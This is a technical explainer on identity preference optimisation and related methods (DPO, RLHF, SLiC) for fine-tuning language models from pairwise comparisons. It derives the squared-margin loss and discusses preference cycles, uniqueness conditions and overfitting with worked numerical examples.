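# Identity Preference Optimisation and Its Game-Theoretic Extensions

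## Pairwise comparisons, reference policies and preference judges

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses. Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) as an alternative to methods that first turn comparisons into numerical scores. Each training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a record of which response somebody preferred. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, up to a fixed target that depends on how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Researchers later applied the method to responses that the model generates during training, rather than to fixed datasets, and found that this version is closely connected to two-player games.

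A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in their mathematical tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write this as π(y|x), the probability of response y to prompt x. The model is then a **policy**, a probability distribution over responses. Everything below holds for each prompt separately, so the notation is shortened to π(y).

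Before preference training, developers train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, then fine-tune it on example answers written by experts. The fine-tuned model usually serves as the **reference policy**, π_ref. It already writes acceptable answers to many prompts, and preference training is meant to improve on it while keeping the trained policy close to π_ref.

In an example from Zeng and colleagues, someone asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology with a new date, while the other suggests saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it. A labeller marks the first as better. The distribution that produced the two responses is the **sampler**, μ. In the theory of IPO, μ generates both responses independently. It can be the reference policy, an older model or a blend of several models.

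Whatever decides between the two responses is the **preference judge**. Its behaviour is a function p(y ≻ y'), the probability that the judge prefers y to y', with one condition attached:

p(y ≻ y') + p(y' ≻ y) = 1.

The condition implies that a response is preferred to itself with probability 1/2. It does not restrict how the probabilities for different pairs are related.

For human judges, Azar and colleagues attribute the randomness to which person answers. If p(y ≻ y') = 0.8, 80% of the relevant population prefers y, and each of those people may be sure of it. A dataset usually records only one person's verdict on the pair, a 1 or a 0, rather than this probability. A trained model or a prompted language model can also act as the judge, in which case p describes that model's output, including its errors.

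Averaging p over opponents gives a **win rate**. The win rate of response y against the sampler is

p(y ≻ μ) = the average of p(y ≻ y') over responses y' from μ,

and the win rate of a policy π against μ averages this once more, over responses from π. By the symmetry condition, any policy has a win rate of exactly one half against itself.

### The price of leaving the reference policy

To keep a policy near π_ref, training needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

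KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)].

The KL divergence of π from π_ref is the average, over responses sampled from π, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability under π to their probability under π_ref. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If π_ref splits its probability evenly between two responses and π moves to 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37. If π gives any probability to a response to which π_ref assigns zero probability, the divergence is infinite.

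Suppose now that every response has a numerical reward r(y). The standard training objective trades expected reward against distance, with the regularisation strength τ as the exchange rate:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

This problem has an exact solution, which Azar and colleagues prove in a few lines. Divide by τ and collect everything under one logarithm:

J(π)/τ = Σ_y π(y) · log[π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / π(y)].

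The numerator inside the logarithm is nearly a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, and define

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z.

Substituting π⋆ gives

J(π)/τ = log Z − KL(π ‖ π⋆).

Z does not depend on π, so maximising J means minimising the divergence from π⋆, and the unique maximum is π = π⋆. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/τ) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Statisticians call this an exponential tilt.

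A smaller τ lets the optimal policy move further from π_ref. Suppose π_ref gives response y a probability of 0.2 and the only alternative 0.8, and the reward for y is one unit higher. The optimal probability of y is then 0.22 with τ = 10, 0.40 with τ = 1, and 0.93 with τ = 0.25.

For a real language model nobody can compute Z. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10^510 possible responses of 100 tokens. Comparing two responses removes the difficulty, because Z appears in both and cancels. Define the **log-ratio margin** of a policy on a pair as

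h(y, y') = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y')/π_ref(y')].

It measures how far training has shifted the odds between the two responses from where the reference policy had them. For the optimal policy the tilt gives

h(y, y') = (r(y) − r(y'))/τ.

Both DPO, described next, and IPO rest on this identity.

### Turning comparisons into scores

The objective J needs a reward, and labellers supply only comparisons. The **Bradley–Terry model**, a statistical model from 1952, fills the gap by assuming that each response has a score r(y) and that

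p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A response has an even chance of being preferred when the two scores are equal, a 73% chance when it leads by one point, and an 88% chance when it leads by two. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the labeller perceives each response's score plus a random error and picks the response that seems to score higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the result is exactly the logistic function σ. This derivation attributes the randomness to the labeller's perception, whereas Azar and colleagues attribute it to which labeller is selected. Under their reading, there is no particular reason for the probabilities to take a logistic form.

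Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the model in two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the dataset by minimising the average of −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. They then generate responses with the policy, score them with the reward model, and update the policy to increase J, typically with proximal policy optimisation.

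In 2023 Rafailov and colleagues showed how to merge the two steps in direct preference optimisation (DPO). Their starting point was the identity above, read backwards. If the optimal policy satisfies h = (r(y) − r(y'))/τ, then the reward difference equals τ·h, and the policy already encodes the reward. Putting τ·h in place of the reward difference in the first-step loss leaves a loss in which only policies appear:

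DPO loss = average of −log σ(τ · h(y_w, y_l)).

The method uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For each pair, the developer computes four probabilities, two under the current policy and two under the reference policy, and updates the current policy by gradient descent.

DPO combines the two steps of RLHF into one but still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and two-step RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the true preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, provided that a best-fitting set of finite scores exists. That policy is the one implied by those scores, even if they fit the preferences badly.

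### Preferences that no score can represent

Three people with perfectly consistent opinions can produce a group preference that no score reproduces. Let them rank three responses as follows.

| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| 3 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, voters 1 and 2 prefer y₂ to y₃, and voters 2 and 3 prefer y₃ to y₁. Each majority has two thirds of the votes. No score r can match all three, because it would need r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁). If all three pairs appear equally often in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the responses equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. RLHF or DPO with those scores would leave the reference policy unchanged. Win rates against a fixed sampler μ can also hide the cycle. When μ is uniform over the three responses, each of them wins half the time.

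Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, when no pair is tied, a score that agrees with every majority exists if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. Without ties, any cycle of more than three responses also contains a cycle of three.

Bradley–Terry constrains the sizes of majorities as well as their directions. If 70% prefer y₁ to y₂ and 70% prefer y₂ to y₃, the model implies that 84% prefer y₁ to y₃. If only 60% do, the majorities still rank y₁ above y₂ above y₃, but the preferences violate the model. The term **general preferences** covers any function p that satisfies the symmetry condition, with or without cycles.

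Despite the theoretical results, it is unclear how often pooled human preferences are cyclic. If three voters each rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 possible outcomes are cyclic, or one in 18. Liu and colleagues show that with at least three labellers, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They prove this for uniformly random rankings and for the Luce model, in which labellers build their rankings by drawing responses one at a time with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. But under the Luce model, the probability that a randomly chosen labeller ranks one response above another follows Bradley–Terry exactly, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The cycles in that model therefore come from chance variation in a small panel, and would be absent from p, which Azar and colleagues define over the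 whole population.

Elections give some direct evidence of how often majority preferences form cycles. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) counted how often ranked ballots produce a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival head to head. Such a winner existed in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian ones. One American exception, a 2021 Minneapolis council race with roughly 10,000 voters, had a cycle with margins of 15, 73 and 225 votes. Of 22,309 online polls, most of them small, only 73.6% had a Condorcet winner, although ties as well as cycles can leave a poll without one. Large electorates choosing among a handful of candidates therefore seem to produce very few cycles among the leading candidates. These figures may not carry over to preference datasets for language models, which have many possible responses and few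 labels for each pair.

There is little evidence on how common preference cycles are among language-model responses. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs its test set of cycles from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, switching the criterion from one pair to the next until the comparisons form a loop. This is a fair test of whether a preference model can represent a cycle, but it doesn't measure how common cycles are.

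The largest relevant body of human votes comes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested the site's Bradley–Terry scores on 1.8 million votes and found a systematic error. When two versions of the same model were compared, the log-odds of the stronger one winning were 1.37 times what the scores implied. For instance, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive contests, while results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Yet more flexible models that can represent preference cycles reduced prediction error on held-out votes by at most about 0.02%, and they did worse than Bradley–Terry scores on pairings absent from the training data.

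These votes compare whole models across many prompts, so averaging could hide cycles among responses to a single prompt. Bakshi and colleagues also looked at human comparisons of summaries, where one policy produced both summaries of the same text. Those pairs were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores implied, but the effect did not appear in the training split alone, and they consider the question unresolved. On present evidence, the better-documented fault of Bradley–Terry is that it gets the odds wrong. A method for general preferences still has to allow for cycles, although nobody has shown that they are frequent in this kind of data.

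### Fixed data, fresh data and two assumptions

Methods also differ in where the compared responses come from. In **offline** training, the sampler is fixed, and the policy learns only from pairs and labels collected beforehand. In **online** training, the current policy generates new responses as it changes, and a judge labels them. DPO and IPO began as offline methods. RLHF is a hybrid because its reward model learns from a fixed dataset while its policy trains on its own new responses.

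Offline training is simpler and needs no judge during training, but a fixed dataset provides no check on a policy whose responses have moved away from it. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, point out that such a policy can achieve a low loss on the recorded pairs while favouring bad responses that the dataset does not cover. One remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy. Another, if the developer can afford it, is to collect judgements on the policy's current responses.

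Azar and colleagues set out to remove two assumptions that RLHF relies on. The first, made in the Bradley–Terry step, is that scores can replace pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted to the collected data remains accurate on the responses the policy later produces. DPO avoids the second because it has no reward model, but its logistic loss retains the first. IPO avoids the first by maximising the win rate against the sampler, still with the KL penalty, and avoids the second by training the policy directly on the recorded comparisons with a squared loss on h. Even without a reward model, an offline policy must still generalise from the recorded pairs to responses that no judge has compared.

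## Deriving the squared-margin loss

Azar and colleagues first released their derivation in October 2023, about five months after the DPO paper. It begins with a family of training objectives that use pairwise preferences directly and contain no reward. RLHF and DPO correspond to one member of this family if the Bradley–Terry model holds. IPO is another member, with a loss that developers can compute from ordinary comparison data.

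### Objectives built from pairwise preferences

Let Ψ be any non-decreasing function that assigns a real number to each probability between 0 and 1. The **Ψ-preference optimisation** objective (ΨPO) is to choose the policy π that maximises

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over y from π and y' from μ, minus τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The policy's responses face opponents from the sampler, and Ψ sets how much each level of preference counts. For a fixed response y, averaging over its opponents gives a single number:

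g(y) = average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) over y' from μ.

The objective is therefore the average of g under π, minus the KL penalty. This is the standard objective J with g in place of the reward, so the exponential tilt solves it:

π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ) / Z.

To recover RLHF, Azar and colleagues set Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of q. Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds, so that p(y ≻ y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')). The log-odds of σ(z) is z itself, which gives Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) = r(y) − r(y') and

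g(y) = r(y) − (average of r over μ).

The subtracted average is the same for every y, so it cancels when we normalise the probabilities by Z. This leaves the RLHF solution with reward r, which is also the DPO solution.

Log-odds give great weight to preferences that are close to unanimous. Raising a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, while raising one from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. If Ψ is instead the identity, Ψ(q) = q, the same changes add 0.1 and 0.009.

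The choice can change which response ranks first. Suppose the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ 99% of the time, y₃ to y₁ 75% of the time and y₃ to y₂ 60% of the time, and the sampler draws all three equally often. A third of each response's comparisons are then with itself, with a preference probability of 50%.

| Response | Average log-odds | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1.17 | 0.580 |
| y₂ | −1.67 | 0.303 |
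| y₃ | 0.50 | 0.617 |

Log-odds rank y₁ first because of its lopsided win over y₂, even though y₃ beats both of the others. The identity ranks y₃ first. These preferences violate Bradley–Terry, so the log-odds objective and DPO no longer agree. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's average win rate against the sampler, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. DPO would therefore also rank y₃ first, given enough data from this sampler.

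Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, derived objectives of this kind differently, by asking how a model can be evaluated from preference data alone. They imposed two conditions. For a single pair of responses, the evaluation must increase with the probability of preference. Across many prompts, responses and opponents, it must weight each one by how often it occurs. They proved that only averages of an increasing function of p meet both conditions, and the first term of ΨPO is such an average.

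Their theorem leaves the choice of function open. They used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on two dialogue datasets with the identity, the logarithm and the log-odds, each at four regularisation strengths. No function was consistently best, and the success of the optimisation predicted the final win rate better than the choice of function did. Choosing the identity therefore needs a different justification.

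### Win rate as the objective

Azar and colleagues wanted a function that stays bounded. A dataset often contains only one verdict on a pair, so the observed preference is exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite and DPO's optimum ignores τ. The identity is bounded and is also the simplest choice. It turns ΨPO into the IPO objective,

maximise p(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the policy's win rate against the sampler minus the price of leaving the reference policy. Now g(y) is p(y ≻ μ), and the optimal policy is

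π⋆(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z.

IPO therefore gives each response a score, which is its win rate against μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise defines IPO as RLHF with the win rate as the reward and the reference policy as the sampler. Unlike a Bradley–Terry score, the win rate exists for any preferences, and using it does not require assuming that it determines the outcome of each individual comparison.

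The score depends on the opponents. In the three-voter cycle described earlier, a uniform sampler gives every response a win rate of one half, so π⋆ equals the reference policy. If the sampler draws y₂ half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each, the win rates become 0.54 for y₁, 0.50 for y₂ and 0.46 for y₃. The optimal policy shifts towards y₁, the response that beats y₂, although the judge's preferences have not changed.

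A case with two responses shows what τ does. Let the sampler and the reference policy both be uniform over y₁ and y₂, and let the judge always prefer y₁. Half of y₁'s opponents are y₁ itself, which it beats with probability 1/2, and half are y₂, which it always beats. Its win rate is 3/4, and that of y₂ is 1/4. The formula for π⋆ gives

π⋆(y₁) = exp(0.75/τ) / [exp(0.75/τ) + exp(0.25/τ)] = σ(0.5/τ).

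If the judge prefers y₁ only 80% of the time, the win rates are 0.65 and 0.35, and π⋆(y₁) = σ(0.3/τ).

| τ | π⋆(y₁) if y₁ always wins | π⋆(y₁) if y₁ wins 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | 0.507 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.574 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.953 |

When the judge always prefers y₁, strong regularisation still keeps the policy near an even split, while weak regularisation brings it close to always answering y₁. With only two responses, the sampler's proportions do not affect the result, because the difference between the win rates is p(y₁ ≻ y₂) − 1/2 for any mixture of the two.

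### From the optimal policy to a squared loss

A developer could train towards π⋆ by reinforcement learning, with p(y ≻ μ) as the reward. This would require an estimate of the win rate of every new response, and it would bring back both the reward model and the reinforcement learning that DPO had removed. Azar and colleagues avoid both by working with pairs. Taking the log-ratio margin of π⋆ on two responses cancels Z and leaves

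h⋆(y, y') = [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)] / τ.

There is one such equation for every pair of responses that the reference policy can produce. Together they determine the policy, because if π satisfies them all, log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals p(y ≻ μ)/τ plus a constant, and the requirement that the probabilities sum to one fixes that constant.

The next step is to replace this system of equations with a single loss, the average squared error over pairs from the sampler:

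L(π) = average over y, y' from μ of ( h(y, y') − [p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)]/τ )².

L is never negative and is zero at π⋆. In this formula, the sampler supplies both the pairs and the opponents that define the win rates, whereas *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) uses a separate distribution for the opponents.

### When the minimum is unique

Suppose μ and π_ref have the same support, meaning that they give positive probability to exactly the same responses. Azar and colleagues prove that π⋆ is then the only minimum of L, local or global, among policies with that support. If L had other minima, training could stop at one of them instead of at π⋆.

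Their proof gives each response its own adjustable number s(y), called a logit, and sets π(y) proportional to exp(s(y)). The margin h then depends on π only through differences s(y) − s(y'), so L is a quadratic function of the logits. Its second-order part is

Σ μ(y) · μ(y') · (s(y) − s(y'))², summed over all pairs.

This sum cannot be negative, so L is convex and every local minimum is a global one. The sum is zero only if all the logits move by the same amount, which leaves every probability unchanged. Therefore, at most one policy minimises L.

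The theorem assumes that each response's logit can vary freely. A neural network computes all the logits from shared parameters, so L need not be convex in those parameters, and the network may be unable to represent π⋆ exactly.

The condition on the supports also matters, as a counterexample with three responses shows. Let π_ref be uniform over y₁, y₂ and y₃, and let μ draw y₁ and y₂ equally often but never y₃. L then contains only the pair y₁ and y₂. It reaches zero whenever

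π(y₁)/π(y₂) = exp([p(y₁ ≻ μ) − p(y₂ ≻ μ)]/τ),

whatever probability y₃ receives. There are infinitely many such policies.

To see how bad some of them are, suppose that y₁ always beats y₂, that y₃ loses to both, and that τ = 1. The IPO objective has one optimum, which gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of about 0.48, 0.29 and 0.23. But a policy that answers y₃ 99% of the time, and splits the remaining 1% between y₁ and y₂ in the ratio 1.65 to 1, also has zero loss. Moving from the reference policy to this one lowers L from 0.125 to zero, but it also lowers the win rate against μ from 33% to below 1% and increases the divergence from π_ref.

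Zhang and Ranganath identify this as a general weakness of methods that train on a fixed set of pairs, including IPO. Such a method often has the same optimum as a regularised win-rate objective, but until training reaches that optimum, a lower loss does not imply a higher win rate or a smaller divergence. One reason is that these methods do not weight the recorded pairs by how often the current policy produces them. Zhang and Ranganath advise developers to choose between saved versions of a model by comparing win rates instead of losses.

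Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023) argue in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* that real preference data almost always contain too few constraints to make the optimum unique, and that the KL regularisation then fails. This criticism holds in practice, because a dataset with one pair of responses per prompt fixes one margin for that prompt and does not directly constrain any other response. Strictly, a language model that samples from its full distribution satisfies the support condition, since it gives every possible response some probability, but the theorem concerns the average over everything the sampler could draw, not over the pairs in one dataset.

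### Replacing win rates with single verdicts

L still contains p(y ≻ μ), which no ordinary dataset records. Estimating it for one response would require comparisons with many opponents. What a dataset does contain is a verdict I(y, y'), equal to 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 if the judge preferred y'. Azar and colleagues put the verdict where the difference in win rates had been:

average over y, y' from μ, and over the verdict, of ( h(y, y') − I(y, y')/τ )².

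Fitting h to the verdicts can recover the correct margin, even though the average verdict on a pair, p(y ≻ y'), generally differs from p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ). In the two-response example with τ = 1 and y₁ always winning, the correct margin is 0.5 when y₁ comes first and −0.5 when y₂ comes first, while the verdicts are 1 and 0. The errors balance when the two orderings are fitted together, so (h − 1)² + (−h − 0)² is minimised at exactly h = 0.5.

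Proposition 3 in their paper shows that the loss with verdicts and the loss with win rates differ only by a constant that does not depend on π, so they have the same minimiser and the same gradient. The proof uses two facts. First, h is additive, meaning that h(y, y') = u(y) − u(y'), where u(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. Second, y and y' are independent draws from the same sampler. Let w(y) be the win rate p(y ≻ μ).

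When expanded, both squares contain the same h² term and a last term that does not involve π. The proof therefore only has to show that the cross-terms agree on average, which means that the average of h · I equals the average of h · (w(y) − w(y')).

Start with the verdicts. Since u(y) depends only on y, the average over the opponent y' can be taken first, and it turns the verdict into w(y). For u(y'), averaging over y turns the verdict into the probability that a random response beats y', which is 1 − w(y'). Hence

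average of h · I = average of u(y) · w(y) − average of u(y') · (1 − w(y')).

Because y and y' have the same distribution, the two averages combine into the average of u(y) · (2w(y) − 1).

For the win rates, multiplying out (u(y) − u(y')) · (w(y) − w(y')) gives two products that involve a single response and two that mix the responses. Independence turns each mixed product into the average of u times the average of w. The average of w is the sampler's win rate against itself, which is 1/2. The total is

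2 · (average of u(y) · w(y)) − 2 · (average of u(y)) · 1/2,

which is again the average of u(y) · (2w(y) − 1).

A single verdict is a very noisy substitute for the difference between two win rates, but it is enough because the additive form of h lets the loss pool all comparisons involving a given response. No judge has to compare one response with many opponents, as long as the dataset as a whole covers them.

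### Using each comparison in both orders

Each record of a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l can enter the loss twice. With y_w first, the verdict is 1. With y_l first, the verdict is 0 and the margin is −h, where h now stands for h(y_w, y_l). Averaging the two terms gives

½ · [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²).

The last term is constant. Dropping it leaves the IPO loss:

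**IPO loss = average over recorded pairs of (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))².**

The 2 in the target comes from averaging a target of 1/τ in one order with a target of 0 in the other. Azar and colleagues note that using both orders also reduces the variance of the estimate.

The loss sets a target relative to the reference policy. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, it is zero when the log of π(y_w)/π(y_l) exceeds the log of π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) by exactly 1/(2τ). This shift multiplies the odds of the preferred response over the rejected one by 1.65 at τ = 1 and by 148 at τ = 0.1. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response ten times as likely as the preferred one. At τ = 1, a policy that fits the pair perfectly still makes the rejected response about six times as likely. A policy can therefore fit the training data perfectly and still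 rank the two responses wrongly, if the reference policy favoured the rejected response strongly enough.

*C2-DPO* (2025) offers another interpretation, in terms of classification. DPO treats σ(τ · h) as the policy's prediction of how often a judge would prefer y_w, and its loss on a single pair keeps falling as that prediction approaches 100%. IPO's target for τ · h is 1/2, so the target prediction is σ(1/2), or about 62%, whatever the value of τ. In DPO's terms, IPO trains on every recorded verdict as if 62% of judges had agreed with it.

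### The training procedure

Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so every margin is initially zero. For each batch of recorded comparisons, the developer computes each pair's h from the same four probabilities as in DPO, averages (h − 1/(2τ))² over the batch and updates π by gradient descent.

The log-probability of a response is the sum over its tokens; some implementations use the average per token, which changes the meaning of τ. The gradient for one pair is

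2 · (h − 1/(2τ)) · ∇[log π(y_w) − log π(y_l)].

While h is below its target, each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one. If h exceeds the target, the update lowers this relative probability.

Azar and colleagues print the loss with an additional factor of τ in front. Calandriello and colleagues use an equivalent form in their code, which follows from expanding the square:

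τ · (h − 1/(2τ))² = τ · h² − h + 1/(4τ).

The last term is constant, and so is the part of h that comes from the reference policy when h appears on its own. What is left to minimise is

−log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] + τ · h².

The first term falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, and the second penalises moving their odds away from those under the reference policy. Their sum is smallest at h = 1/(2τ).

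The additional factor changes the size of the updates but not the location of the minimum. At the start of training, the derivative of the loss with respect to h is −1/τ without the factor and −1 with it. Under plain gradient descent, reducing τ from 1 to 0.1 therefore makes the first step ten times as large without the factor, but does not change it when the factor is included. A learning rate tuned for one version may not suit the other. Optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam, largely remove the difference.

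For a simple class of policies, no gradient descent is necessary. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, consider policies in which π(y) is proportional to exp(θ · φ(y)), where φ(y) is a fixed vector of features and θ is the vector of parameters to learn. They motivate this with the practice of fine-tuning only a model's last layer. With a uniform reference policy, h is θ · (φ(y_w) − φ(y_l)), and the IPO loss becomes an ordinary linear regression of the constant 1/(2τ) on feature differences. If the rows of a matrix X hold those differences, the solution is

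θ = (1/(2τ)) · (XᵀX)⁻¹ · Xᵀ1,

where 1 is a column of ones. Halving τ doubles every parameter. The formula requires XᵀX to be invertible, so the recorded pairs must differ along every feature direction. This is the support problem again in another form: if no recorded pair differs in some feature, the data cannot determine that feature's weight.

### Labels that are probabilities

A trained preference model can report p(y ≻ y') itself instead of a yes or a no. Calandriello and colleagues then weight the losses for the two possible verdicts by their probabilities:

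p · (h − 1/(2τ))² + (1 − p) · (h + 1/(2τ))².

The second term is the IPO loss with the responses exchanged. Collecting terms, and dropping a constant, gives a single square,

(h − (2p − 1)/(2τ))²,

the form in which it appears in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024). The target for a pair is now (p − 1/2)/τ. It is zero when the judge is indifferent, 0.3/τ when p = 0.8, and 1/(2τ) when the judge is certain. Probabilistic labels have the same expected gradient as single verdicts drawn with those probabilities, without the noise from the draw.

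*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* also proposes a variant that keeps the target at 1/(2τ) for every pair and multiplies the squared error by (2p − 1)², so pairs on which the judge is nearly indifferent have little influence. But this changes the optimum. With only two responses, a 60% preference and a 100% preference would lead to the same policy, whereas IPO's optimal margin is five times as large for the 100% preference.

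With more than two responses, the targets for individual pairs usually conflict. In the earlier example, y₁ beats y₂ 99% of the time, y₃ beats y₁ 75% of the time and y₃ beats y₂ 60% of the time. Under a uniform sampler, these preferences give the following values. Dividing each value by τ gives the corresponding margin.

| Pair | Target from the pair alone, p − 1/2 | Optimal value, difference in win rates |
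|---|---|---|
| y₁ against y₂ | 0.49 | 0.277 |
| y₂ against y₃ | −0.10 | −0.313 |
| y₃ against y₁ | 0.25 | 0.037 |

For any policy, the margins around the loop from y₁ to y₂ to y₃ and back sum to zero, because each response's log-ratio is added once and subtracted once. The targets sum to 0.64. Minimising the squared loss spreads this discrepancy equally, leaving an error of 0.213 on each pair. IPO can be trained on preferences that no set of scores can reproduce, but it still learns a set of scores, the one that fits those preferences most closely in squared error.

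That fit depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Suppose someone assembles the data by hand and leaves out comparisons of y₁ with y₃. The loss can then match both remaining targets exactly, with margins of 0.49/τ for y₁ over y₂ and −0.10/τ for y₂ over y₃. These add up to a margin of 0.39/τ for y₁ over y₃, although the judge prefers y₃ to y₁ 75% of the time. Independent draws from a uniform sampler would have included the missing pair and put y₃ slightly ahead. When developers select pairs another way, such as matching the best of several responses with the worst, Proposition 3 no longer applies, and the trained policy need not maximise the regularised win rate against any sampler.

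## Why a bounded target resists overfitting

When a pair has only one recorded verdict, DPO's loss keeps falling as the log-ratio margin h grows, while IPO's loss is smallest at h = 1/(2τ) and rises beyond it. Azar and colleagues give this difference as their main practical argument for IPO.

### Three loss shapes

Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), also from 2023, falls between the two. Its original loss, which *3D-Properties* (2024) writes out, compares the log-probabilities of the two responses without using π_ref. A separate term keeps raising the probability of the preferred response. Calandriello and colleagues use a later version that divides by the reference probabilities, which makes the loss a function of h.

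| Method | Loss on one pair | Derivative with respect to h |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(τh) | −τ · σ(−τh), never zero |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − τh) | −τ below h = 1/τ, zero above |
| IPO | (h − 1/(2τ))² | 2h − 1/τ, zero at h = 1/(2τ) |

Gradient descent raises h where the loss's derivative is negative and lowers it where the derivative is positive. With τ = 1, all three losses raise h from zero. At h = 5, the derivative is −0.007 for DPO, zero for SLiC and 9 for IPO, so DPO still raises h slightly, SLiC leaves it unchanged and IPO lowers it.

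IPO's pull back toward the target matters because pairs share responses and, in a neural network, parameters, so an update for one pair can push another past its target. IPO corrects this overshoot, but SLiC does not. A policy that never produces the rejected response has zero SLiC loss, so a policy trained with SLiC stays near the reference policy only because training starts there and stops once h reaches 1/τ.

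Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, place all three losses in one family, in which any convex function that slopes downwards at h = 0 can serve as the loss. Near h = 0, every smooth member of the family resembles the squared loss. For DPO the expansion is

−log σ(τh) ≈ log 2 − τh/2 + τ²h²/8,

which is smallest at h = 2/τ, four times IPO's target for the same τ. A given value of τ therefore regularises DPO much less than IPO, even before the curves separate. In summarisation experiments by Tang and colleagues, IPO did best at a τ of about 0.5 and DPO at about 10, with similar peak win rates.

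### When one response always wins

Suppose that there are two responses, a uniform reference policy and a judge who prefers y₁ with probability p. Averaged over verdicts, the DPO loss is

−p · log σ(τh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−τh),

and its minimum is at h = log[p/(1 − p)]/τ. IPO's minimum is at h = (p − 1/2)/τ. With strong regularisation, τ = 10, the optimal probabilities of y₁ are as follows.

| Judge prefers y₁ | DPO | IPO |
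|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.535 | 0.507 |
| 99% | 0.613 | 0.512 |
| 99.99% | 0.715 | 0.512 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.512 |

When y₁ is preferred to y₂ 100% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model can match the preference only with an infinite gap between their scores. Dividing an infinite gap by τ leaves it infinite, so DPO's optimum gives y₂ zero probability for every τ.

Truly unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples often produce unanimous records. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair of responses where the true preference for one over the other is 80%. If n people judge the pair independently, the chance that they all agree is 0.8ⁿ + 0.2ⁿ.

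| Verdicts on the pair | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 68% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |

IPO also fits the wrong margin from a single verdict. The correct margin is 0.3/τ, but IPO fits 1/(2τ) four times in five and −1/(2τ), which favours the wrong response, one time in five. The error is bounded, though, and a larger τ reduces it. DPO's optimum on the same record always produces the recorded winner, even in the one case in five where that winner is the wrong response.

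With more than two responses, DPO has no finite optimum if the compared responses can be split into two groups, with one group winning every recorded comparison between them. Raising the winning group's scores then always lowers the loss. A dataset with one comparison per prompt meets this condition at every prompt.

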